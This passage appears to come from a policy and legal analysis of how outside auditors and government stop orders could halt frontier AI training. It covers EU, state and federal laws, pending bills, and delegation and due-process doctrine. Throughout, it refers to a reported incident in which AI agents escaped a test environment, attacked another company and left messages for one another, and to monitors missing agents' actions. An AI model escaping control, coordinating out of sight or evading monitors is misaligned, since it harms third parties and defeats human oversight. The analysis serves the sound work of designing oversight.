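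However, the procedure is slow. Developers have the procedural rights in the EU's general product enforcement rules, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex. These rights normally include at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, except in urgent cases. The Act also mostly exempts research and testing on models that have not reached the market. The Commission could restrict sales of GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe, but it had no clear power over the unreleased prototype behind most of the July attack.

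No withdrawal, recall or fine under these articles appears to have become public by early December. That is weak evidence about the Commission's willingness to act, because four months is a short time to build a case and the Commission's requests for documents may be confidential.

The AI Act lets private reviewers block sales of some products, but not of frontier models. It has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. A few kinds of high-risk system, mainly some biometric systems and AI inside products that already need outside certification, must have a certificate from a notified body. Article 44 requires notified bodies to suspend or withdraw these certificates on much the same terms as for medical devices. They must give reasons, and the company can appeal.

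Notified bodies can't use this power over AI yet, because the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. Legislators could extend Article 44 to frontier models, but notified bodies would need a technical standard for certifying those models.

### The Digital Services Act's audits

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has required audits for several years. Under Article 37, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. In the last two cases, the auditor also recommends specific measures and a timetable.

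The platform then has one month to comply with the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't, and if it rejects a recommendation, it must also say what it will do instead. A negative opinion does not oblige the platform to switch anything off. For example, if the auditor finds that a platform's system for removing illegal posts is too slow, the system can keep running while the platform prepares its explanation.

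Platforms published their first audits in late 2024, and auditors gave many platforms a negative opinion on at least one obligation. So the auditors were willing to criticise the companies that paid them, which some sceptics of paid audits would not have predicted. It is harder to tell how much the audits changed the platforms, since most platforms were adjusting to a new law anyway.

The Commission enforces compliance and can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches that included an inadequate public database of advertisements. It had opened its own investigation two years earlier, before auditors finished their first reports. Two years may be tolerable for a badly designed database, but a training run would be over before then.

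### Illinois, California and New York

Three American states have laws aimed at frontier developers, and all rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. A developer that breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside reviewers, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to use any.

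New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original version would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban, which was the provision most likely to stop a release.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which is the only one of the three laws to require an outside audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, a developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards, according to Skadden's *Illinois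 Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published.

The auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The audit mainly covers the developer's own safety framework. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the auditor must describe any noncompliance and make recommendations. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted report, and sends the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to the technology vendor Carahsoft.

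None of these summaries describes a pass mark or a halt after a bad report. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to monitor every action that agents take, and the auditor finds that the monitors miss 2 percent. The developer has broken its promise, and the auditor's report is good evidence for the attorney general. But a $1 million penalty is less than the cost of a five-hour halt at $5 million a day. If the auditor came only once a year, the training run could also have finished months before the auditor found the problem.

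Publication might hurt the developer more than the fine, because customers and insurers would learn that a specialist had caught it breaking its own rules. Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process so that insiders can raise problems between audits. Developers must send monthly updates to employees who use it and give officers and directors a quarterly summary. An engineer who noticed OpenAI's agents leaving messages for one another in May could have used such a process, although a quarterly summary might not have reached the board before July.

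California took a voluntary approach to outside review in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", reviewers with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes its framework as voluntary and flexible. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

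The text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that the bill does not require anyone to hire a reviewer or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or deploying AI. By January 2028, a state agency must write procedures for designating reviewers and for suspending them over conflicts of interest, misrepresentations or cybersecurity lapses. Reviewers may charge market rates but can't accept a fee that depends on their findings. Their annual reports to the state cover their methods and funding but not their findings about particular companies.

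A developer might still want an audit, because SB 813 makes it relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. The developer could show that a designated reviewer had examined its safeguards. But if the review was unfavourable, the opposing lawyers would want to see it.

California's SB 813 may matter most for its effect on the supply of auditors. Illinois will need competent auditors by 2028, and California is writing criteria for recognising them on almost the same schedule.

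### New York City's audits without a pass mark

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool that substantially helps decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and of different racial and ethnic groups, but the law sets no pass mark. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

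Local Law 144 requires the employer to have an audit but doesn't require the tool to pass it. If the audit showed that the tool selected women half as often as men, the law would still let the employer publish the figures and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws might forbid that, but someone would have to sue to enforce them.

In 2024, researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports looked at 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to applicants from only 13. They called this "null compliance" because they couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool influences hiring enough to need an audit, so an employer that publishes nothing might not use such a tool, might think its tool is exempt, or might be ignoring the law.

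The city did little to check whether companies complied. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency had received only two complaints in two years, probably because rejected applicants usually don't know that software was involved. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

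Illinois will probably avoid the worst of this. Only a few companies train models large enough for its law to cover, and it is widely known which ones they are. The attorney general receives the audit report whether or not anyone complains. Auditors also have a standard to apply, so they can find that a developer failed to meet it. But the developer writes most of that standard in its own framework. A company that promised to monitor "high-risk" agents, and decided for itself which agents those were, would have nearly as much discretion as a New York employer.

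### The laws compared

The table covers laws in force or enacted by early December 2026.

| Law | Must the company hire an outside auditor? | Must it pass? | Who can order a change? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, general-purpose models** | No | No audit to pass | European Commission, including a withdrawal | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **EU AI Act, high-risk systems** (from December 2027) | Some must | Yes, if the system needs a certificate | Notified bodies can suspend certificates; national authorities can order corrections | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
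| **EU Digital Services Act** | Yes, annually | No; it must comply or explain | European Commission | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| **California SB 53** | No | No audit to pass | No stop power; attorney general can seek penalties | $1 million per violation |
| **New York RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | No | No audit to pass | No stop power; attorney general can seek penalties | $1 million, then $3 million |
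| **Illinois SB 315** (audits from January 2028) | Yes, annually | No | No stop power reported; attorney general can seek penalties | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **California SB 813 and AB 1405** | No | No | Nobody; the state oversees auditors | SB 813 creates no penalty for developers |
| **New York City Local Law 144** | Yes, annually, to use a hiring tool | No | City can fine an employer that has no audit | $1,500 per violation |

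The laws that require an audit of every covered company don't require the company to pass. Europe does require companies to earn certain certificates, but these don't apply to frontier models.

### When a deadline lets the developer ship

A future law could require an evaluation before every release and still fail to hold back a dangerous model. Suppose evaluators get 30 days, after which the developer may release the model even if they haven't finished. If the developer doesn't provide access until day 20, or the tests take five weeks, the model can ship before anyone knows the result.

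American law has both kinds of deadline. Companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust authorities and normally wait 30 days. If the authorities do nothing, the companies may complete the deal. A drug company, by contrast, can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, even if the agency misses its target date.

Evaluators would prefer the drug rule, since they already run out of time on many of their tests. But under that rule, an understaffed or overcautious agency could block a harmless model indefinitely, much as Dean Ball feared.

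Merger law has a partial solution. If the authorities ask for more information within the first 30 days, the waiting period continues until the companies have supplied it, and usually for another 30 days. An AI law could likewise pause the waiting period whenever a developer withheld access. Stalling would then hurt the developer, and evaluators would still have to finish eventually.

Exceptions can have the same effect as deadlines. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to outside evaluations of their riskiest models. But a developer may proceed without one if it can't find a qualified evaluator after a reasonable search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. Because so few evaluators are available, this could happen quite often.

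### The AI Kill Switch Act

The American federal government has no general power to license AI models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in 2026, disclaims mandatory licensing. When the administration restricted a model in June, it used export controls. Congress would have to create a power to halt training or internal use, and two House bills from July 2026 would create one in different ways.

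Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require covered companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow, restrict or shut down the system, in proportion to the danger.

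Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary could act only after an incident had happened, not on a warning that monitors were failing. An incident can be ten deaths or $100 million of damage, but it can also be a model hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. A model that cheats on its tasks might therefore qualify without hurting anyone.

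The bill favours keeping a system off while the company objects. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order and must obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, four times the cost of a halt in the earlier example. The department would have to verify that the company had complied.

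But the act might not have applied to the attack that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, and the main model was an unreleased prototype. A government lawyer could argue that the testing exception covers only controlled environments, which the agents had left, but would have no similar argument for covering the prototype.

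Outside reviewers have no role in the bill. An evaluator who saw a model evading its monitors could telephone the department, as anyone could.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would connect outside reviewers to a stop order. Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced it on the same day as Lieu's bill. Like the Illinois law, it would require large developers to commission a yearly audit of compliance with their own safety frameworks. The biggest companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a Commerce Department-licensed reviewer to conduct continuous assessments.

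The licensed reviewer would have a right to see unredacted records and to have access to staff and systems, and it would review internal use as well as releases. It would report to the department and the developer at least every six months. The developer would then have two weeks to describe how it was carrying out the recommendations, and the reviewer would have another week to judge whether the response was adequate. The bill does not expressly penalise a developer whose response the reviewer finds inadequate.

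If the reviewer decides that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Only the Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The reviewer therefore has a duty to refer, but no stop-work authority.

The Secretary's power is specified unusually well:

- A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary need only have made a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, and may skip advance notice if there is no time for it.
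- The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a fresh finding.
- Every order must state the criteria for lifting it. If the developer applies to have it lifted, the Secretary must decide within 14 days.
- The developer can have a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, but the work stays stopped. Courts generally can't block a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds.
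- Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeys faces up to ten years in prison.

An order would also bind outsiders who knowingly helped the developer evade it, possibly including a cloud provider. If the developer resisted, a judge would have to order compliance without requiring proof of irreparable harm. An evaluator enforcing a private contract could not count on a court doing the same.

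The weak point is the threshold of catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The July attack caused far less harm than that. A reviewer could have argued that a thousand uncontrolled agents on the internet still posed such a risk, but would have had to do so within days and on incomplete evidence.

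The earlier finding that monitors miss 2 percent of agents' actions would probably not qualify either. If the finding undermined an earlier assessment, the reviewer could send a supplementary report within seven days. The developer would have seven days to respond, and the reviewer would have seven more to comment. The developer's formal answer would reach the department up to 21 days after the report arrived. The training run in that example had three weeks left, so it could finish before the department received the answer.

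A court injunction is a less obvious route that might work better. The bill would require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and the US attorney general could ask a court to enforce that requirement. If a framework committed a developer to complete monitoring and the monitoring lapsed, a judge could order the developer to restore it without proof of an imminent catastrophe. This resembles the rule-based triggers that are easiest for a reviewer to establish, although a court case would be much slower than a 72-hour hold.

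The bill also gives reviewers strong reasons to be strict. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a reviewer's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the reviewer had identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy. Licensed reviewers would be largely immune from lawsuits over catastrophes. A reviewer could therefore lose its licence for missing a danger but would rarely lose anything by raising a false alarm. This might offset the pressure to please a paying client, but it could also produce more warnings than the department can handle.

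### Anthropic's draft and other proposals

Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), registered outside evaluators would have to notify the Commerce Department of an imminent risk within 72 hours, as in the FRONTIER Act. The bill also uses that act's thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people, and the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. But to halt a model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

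The difference is similar to that between American mine inspectors, who can order a mine cleared themselves, and ordinary workplace inspectors, who need a court order. A judge would protect developers from a rash or politically motivated order, and it is reasonable for Anthropic to want that protection after the government withdrew access to one of its models in June. Going to court would add at least some hours of delay, plus the time needed to explain a training run to a judge unfamiliar with them.

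Both proposals would also limit the government. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only under the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

Other proposals would restrict AI systems before a danger appears. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal charters for AI companies that would require government approval before high-risk systems are released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that this is a framework, not yet a bill. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a new safety agency existed, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI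 Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Neither proposal would leave the decision to a private evaluator.

### Prospects in Congress

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Lieu's was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and he wanted to pass it before the current Congress ended in early January. Any bill that fails to pass by then will have to start again in the next Congress.

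As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own transparency, outside audit and incident reporting requirements on AI developers, so it could displace the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit takes place. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that the new version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte.

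Another bipartisan group published an outline for AI safety legislation the same day (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Lieu, too, is drafting a broader bill on testing and audits.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Fifty-six votes are four short of the 60 normally needed to end a filibuster, and both majorities are well below the two-thirds needed to override a veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry and encourages companies to police themselves. A federal stop order will therefore need some Republican votes and probably the president's signature. An audit requirement looks easier to pass, because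 the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft and the Illinois law all provide for outside review and let the developer keep working after most bad reports.

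## Legal limits on giving private reviewers public power

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would both require an outside reviewer to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger, but neither would let the reviewer halt the work. A law that did would face a constitutional challenge and might well be struck down. American courts limit how much government power a statute can give to a private body, and an order to stop training, backed by fines, is almost certainly government power. The European Union has a similar limit on delegation. Developers could also argue that a stop order denied them a fair procedure or violated their freedom of speech, though those arguments look weaker.

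### From coal to racehorses

In 1935 Congress let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's soft coal and representatives of more than half of the miners agree on maximum working hours that would bind the whole industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because private companies would be regulating their own competitors. Congress then passed a law that let producers only propose minimum prices, which a government commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that law in 1940.

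The principle has changed little since. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld an arrangement in which a private company prepares forecasts that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses to set the fees telecoms carriers pay into a subsidy fund. The Court did so partly because the FCC appoints the company's board and can revise the forecasts before they take effect. The Congressional Research Service (2026) summarises the rule as allowing private actors an advisory role so long as federal officials have "decision-making authority". Under FCC rules, a forecast counts as approved if the commission does nothing for 14 days. A private proposal can therefore take effect without officials acting on it, at least if they had a chance to reject it first.

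It is much less clear whether a private body may act first and answer to an agency afterwards, as a reviewer with stop-work authority would. The best evidence comes from the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private nonprofit corporation that Congress authorized in 2020 to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety, with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) overseeing it. At first the FTC could check only whether a proposed rule was consistent with the statute and existing rules. When people objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's view.

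The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, found this unconstitutional in 2022. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. According to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), all three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking system have upheld it.

Courts could still invalidate that repair, which Congress made in a large 2023 spending package. Gibbs (2026), in *Federal laws under threat after court ruling*, reports that on 20 November the Fifth Circuit ruled, nine to eight, that the House had passed the package without a constitutional quorum. The court did not invalidate the whole package, but if a later court applied the same reasoning to the horse-racing amendment, the FTC would lose the power that saved the Authority's rules.

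### Whether later review is enough

The courts disagree about enforcement. The Authority and a private partner can investigate, issue subpoenas, search stables, impose fines and suspensions, and sue for injunctions. A person they punish can appeal to an administrative judge and then ask the FTC to review the case, but the penalty usually applies in the meantime. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Duncan (2026) describes a veterinarian who left two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. Private investigators found them, and he received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban. The FTC declined to review his case. By June 2026 the Authority had listed more than 3,300 rulings.

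Writing for the Fifth Circuit, Duncan held that these enforcement powers are unconstitutional on their face, meaning that the defect is in the statute itself, not in how the Authority handled a particular case. He reasoned that by the time the FTC can reverse a fine, the Authority has already searched, charged and punished somebody without any official's agreement. He compared this to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing the fines afterwards. The enthusiasts would clearly be enforcing the law. The FTC has no role when the Authority sues for an injunction.

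The Sixth Circuit instead upheld the law in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* in December 2025, because the FTC has "the final say" over the main provisions on rulemaking and enforcement. In an earlier ruling, the same court had suggested that the FTC could issue regulations to control how the Authority investigates. Duncan objected that an agency can't use a regulation to rearrange powers that Congress divided in the statute. The Eighth Circuit had agreed with the Sixth in 2024, but the Supreme Court set aside all three courts' decisions after *Consumers' Research* and told them to reconsider. By July the Eighth Circuit had not issued a new decision.

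The D.C. Circuit took a narrower approach in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). FINRA is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and federal law requires almost every broker to belong to it. FINRA began a fast-track proceeding to expel Alpine for allegedly disobeying an earlier order. The court held that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that FINRA may not expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business, so winning at the SEC months later would have done it little good. The ruling was preliminary, and the court let FINRA's own hearing go ahead.

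A 72-hour hold on a training run seems less drastic than an expulsion. The developer can resume from its last checkpoint, and at the earlier example's $5 million a day it loses $15 million, which would not ruin a frontier company. A judge who followed *Alpine* could therefore allow the hold. But the Fifth Circuit's reasoning doesn't depend on how much the private body's action costs the developer or whether it is reversible. Under that reasoning, a reviewer who orders a halt has already enforced the law, even if an agency cancels the order the next day.

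The Supreme Court may settle the disagreement. The losing states asked for review in May, according to the docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). In September, Supreme Court Report, a website that tracks petitions, listed another from Gulf Coast Racing, a company that had sued over the law in Texas. The site estimated a 28 percent chance that the Court would hear that petition, compared with about 4 percent for an ordinary paid petition. Meanwhile, FBT Gibbons reports that the Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold, so the Authority still operates in Texas and Mississippi.

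OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, and the federal appeals court that covers California is not among the three that have ruled on the horse-racing law. But a developer with operations in Texas, or a trade association with members there, could probably sue in Texas, so anyone drafting a national statute should assume that the strictest court will hear the first case.

### Writing a statute that could survive

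Duncan distinguished the Authority from FINRA by listing powers that the SEC has and the FTC lacks. He expressed no opinion on whether FINRA's own position is constitutional. Still, his list is a fairly good guide to what an AI statute would need:

- The agency can confirm, change or cancel a reviewer's order at any time, whether or not the developer appeals.
- The agency can investigate a developer and issue stop orders itself.
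- The agency can revoke a reviewer's licence, or take over her powers in a particular case.
- The statute grants all these powers expressly, so that nobody has to argue that the agency could create them by regulation.

The legally safest design has the agency decide before work stops. Suppose a reviewer discovers that a developer's monitors miss 2 percent of its agents' actions. She sends her finding and a proposed order to a duty officer at the agency, who has four hours to approve, change or reject the order. The developer must stop only if the officer signs, so the reviewer only advises. Four hours is a long time if agents are already attacking somebody, but it is much shorter than the eight days between the alert of 27 June and OpenAI's brief shutdown on 5 July.

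The officer must be free to refuse to sign. If the statute required her to sign whenever the reviewer's paperwork was complete, she would be in roughly the FTC's position in the horseshoe dispute. She would also need enough technical help to form her own view, or a developer would argue that she approved whatever the reviewer sent her.

A statute could instead make a reviewer's certificate one condition of a government approval. The Fifth Circuit upheld a similar arrangement in *Texas v. Rettig* (2021), where federal rules required an actuary to certify certain Medicaid contracts under standards written by a private professional board. The court allowed this because the health department still decided whether to approve the contracts, although three Supreme Court justices later expressed doubts. The precedent would be useful if Congress required approval for frontier training, but no such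 requirement exists now.

### Who appoints the reviewer

The Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint "officers of the United States", the people who hold continuing positions with significant federal authority. The Senate must confirm the most senior ones. The horse-racing Authority chooses its own directors. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that these directors are officers, because otherwise the government could escape constitutional limits by giving its power to a private company.

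Duncan rejected that argument, relying on a 1995 Supreme Court decision about Amtrak, the passenger railway. Under that decision, a corporation is part of the government if the government created it by special law, for governmental purposes, and kept permanent authority to appoint most of its board. The Authority met none of these conditions. METR and Apollo Research probably wouldn't either, since private people founded them and choose their leaders. But Gulf Coast wants the Supreme Court to decide this question, so the answer could change.

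Congress could avoid the problem by having the Secretary of Commerce appoint each person who may issue orders. Each appointee would then be a federal official working alongside an evaluator, which would also remove most of the delegation problem. But appointees would lose much of their independence from the government, which would worry developers that feared politically motivated orders.

### Power that a developer accepts

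A private body has more freedom if its authority rests on consent. In April 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit decided *Navarro v. United States Center for SafeSport*, a case about a nonprofit that investigates abuse in Olympic sports. Three equestrian trainers whom SafeSport had barred without first holding hearings sued, arguing that a private organisation was unconstitutionally using government power. Courthouse News' *Fourth Circuit affirms SafeSport's role as Olympic watchdog* reports that the court did not consider SafeSport a state actor and noted that its authority is limited to people who voluntarily join amateur sports organisations.

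The same reasoning supports the contractual stop clause. If Anthropic freely agrees that METR may halt a run for 72 hours, METR's power comes from Anthropic's consent, and the delegation rules probably don't apply. They might apply if a statute forbade training without such a contract. Brokers, for example, agree to join FINRA, but they can't lawfully stay in business otherwise. Congress could offer a benefit in return for consent, such as protection from certain lawsuits, as long as developers could realistically refuse. It is hard to predict how good an offer could be before a court called it coercion.

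The delegation cases above limit Congress, while state legislatures are bound by their own constitutions, under which the tests vary. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down a private foundation's power to tax cotton growers for pest control. It considered, among other things, whether a public body could meaningfully review the foundation's decisions, whether the foundation had a financial interest, and how narrow its power was. A state might therefore be able to give an auditor a power that Congress could not, subject to the state's own constitution and federal due process.

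### A fair procedure for a 72-hour hold

The Constitution forbids the government to take a person's liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice and some chance to object, but not always a full hearing beforehand. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court let the government stop a man's disability payments before such a hearing because he could respond in writing first and recover the money later if he won. The Court weighed three things: his interest in the payments, the risk of a mistake and how much extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

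The developer's interest is the $15 million it would lose in a 72-hour hold. In the earlier invented example, about three in four first alarms were false, so wrongful losses would average about $11 million per hold. A hearing beforehand would catch some of these errors, but one thorough enough to settle whether agents had escaped would take days, and the run would continue throughout. A one-hour call with the developer's engineers would cost almost nothing and might show that the alarm came from a broken dashboard or a misread log. A well-drafted statute would require the call unless the danger was too urgent, much as a Swedish safety representative must speak to the employer before stopping work.

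The government's interest is preventing harm to people outside the company. The closest precedent is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that required inspectors to halt surface mining immediately if it threatened public safety or significant, imminent environmental harm. Operators could ask for temporary relief and had to receive an answer within five days. Officials had later overturned some of the inspectors' orders, but the Court took this as a sign that the review procedure worked, not that the standard for issuing orders was defective.

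The review has to be prompt, however. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing. But it found the procedure unconstitutional because state law set no deadline for the hearing and allowed another 30 days for a decision, so a trainer could serve the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it.

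A 72-hour hold could have the same defect. If the agency took a week to answer an appeal, the hold would end first. A hold ordered by a public official would very probably survive a due process challenge if it required a specific trigger and written reasons, and if the agency answered appeals within about 24 hours.

The mining inspectors in *Hodel* worked for the government, so the case does not settle what happens when a private reviewer gives the order. A private reviewer's financial interests would matter much more. Duncan rejected a due process challenge to the horse-racing Authority because the statute bars people with financial interests in the horses from the Authority's board, and the challengers offered little evidence against the members except their biographies. An AI statute would need similar exclusions. Accenture, which owns the evaluator Faculty, promotes Anthropic's products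 to businesses. If Faculty could halt a training run at OpenAI, OpenAI could reasonably compare itself to the smaller producers in *Carter Coal*.

### Whether code and weights are speech

A developer could also argue that a stop order violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the US government told him he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeals judges in California held that his source code was protected expression. They also held that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little access to a court. The court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government then loosened its rules and that panel never ruled. *Bernstein* is therefore not settled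 law, although people often cite it that way.

Later decisions are more solid. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A third, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The order targeted what the program did when run, and courts give the government more room to restrict that than ideas.

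Model weights are a harder case than source code, which programmers can read. Nobody can read billions of weights as a text, although researchers learn things by studying them. No appeals court appears to have decided whether weights are protected. The law on outputs is also unsettled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal trial judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

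Blocking a developer from publishing weights would raise the most serious free speech problem, because courts are especially suspicious of orders that prevent publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. A statute that allowed stop orders against open-weight releases should probably include the same protections.

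Halting an internal training run stops a computation, and nobody outside the company was about to receive anything. Developers would reply that the government can't evade the First Amendment by interfering at an earlier stage. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, and a stop-work statute would likewise single out one industry. But unlike paper and ink, an AI system can cause harm before anything is released. OpenAI's agents broke into another company during training and testing. In 1986 the Court let New York close an adult bookshop used for prostitution because the state's reason for closing it was unrelated to the books.

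A stop order would be easier to defend if its trigger had nothing to do with what the model says, such as a missing monitor or an escape from a sandbox. A court would probably strike down an order that halted training because the model was learning to argue for unwelcome political opinions.

### The European rule on delegation

The European rule also came from a dispute in heavy industry. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, let two private bodies run a scheme to subsidise imported scrap metal. These bodies helped determine how much each steelmaker owed. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill, and the Court of Justice annulled it in 1958.

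Under the *Meroni* doctrine, a European institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can strictly review their use against objective criteria. It may not delegate wide discretion, because that would transfer responsibility for policy to the delegate. The delegate must also meet the duties that would bind the institution itself, such as giving reasons.

The court relaxed this limit somewhat in 2014, in case C-270/12. A regulation had empowered the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) in an emergency to ban short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. Britain argued that this gave ESMA too much discretion. The court disagreed, because ESMA could act only if a threat to financial markets or stability had cross-border effects and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. ESMA also had to consult other bodies and review each ban at least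 every three months, and companies could challenge a ban in court.

An emergency stop order for AI could follow that pattern closely. But ESMA is a public body created by EU legislation, and the court stressed this when it distinguished ESMA from the private bodies in *Meroni*. The 2014 judgment therefore strongly supports giving such a power to a European AI agency, but offers much weaker support for giving it to a private evaluator. An evaluator that checked whether a listed monitor was running would have little discretion, so the delegation might pass even the older *Meroni* test, but it would almost certainly fail if the evaluator decided whether a model posed a "systemic risk".

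Notified bodies are a partial counterexample, since they are mostly private and can withdraw a certificate that a manufacturer needs. But they are designated by national authorities and apply detailed requirements. This suggests that under European law a private body can block a sale by refusing a certificate, when the criteria are specific and a public authority supervises. The example gives weaker support for letting a private body order a company to stop work in progress.

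### Three designs compared

The table applies these rules to three hypothetical statutes. In the first, a private evaluator's stop order is final. In the second, the order takes effect at once but lapses after 72 hours unless an agency confirms it. In the third, the evaluator's finding has no effect on the developer until an agency decides, which it must do by a deadline.

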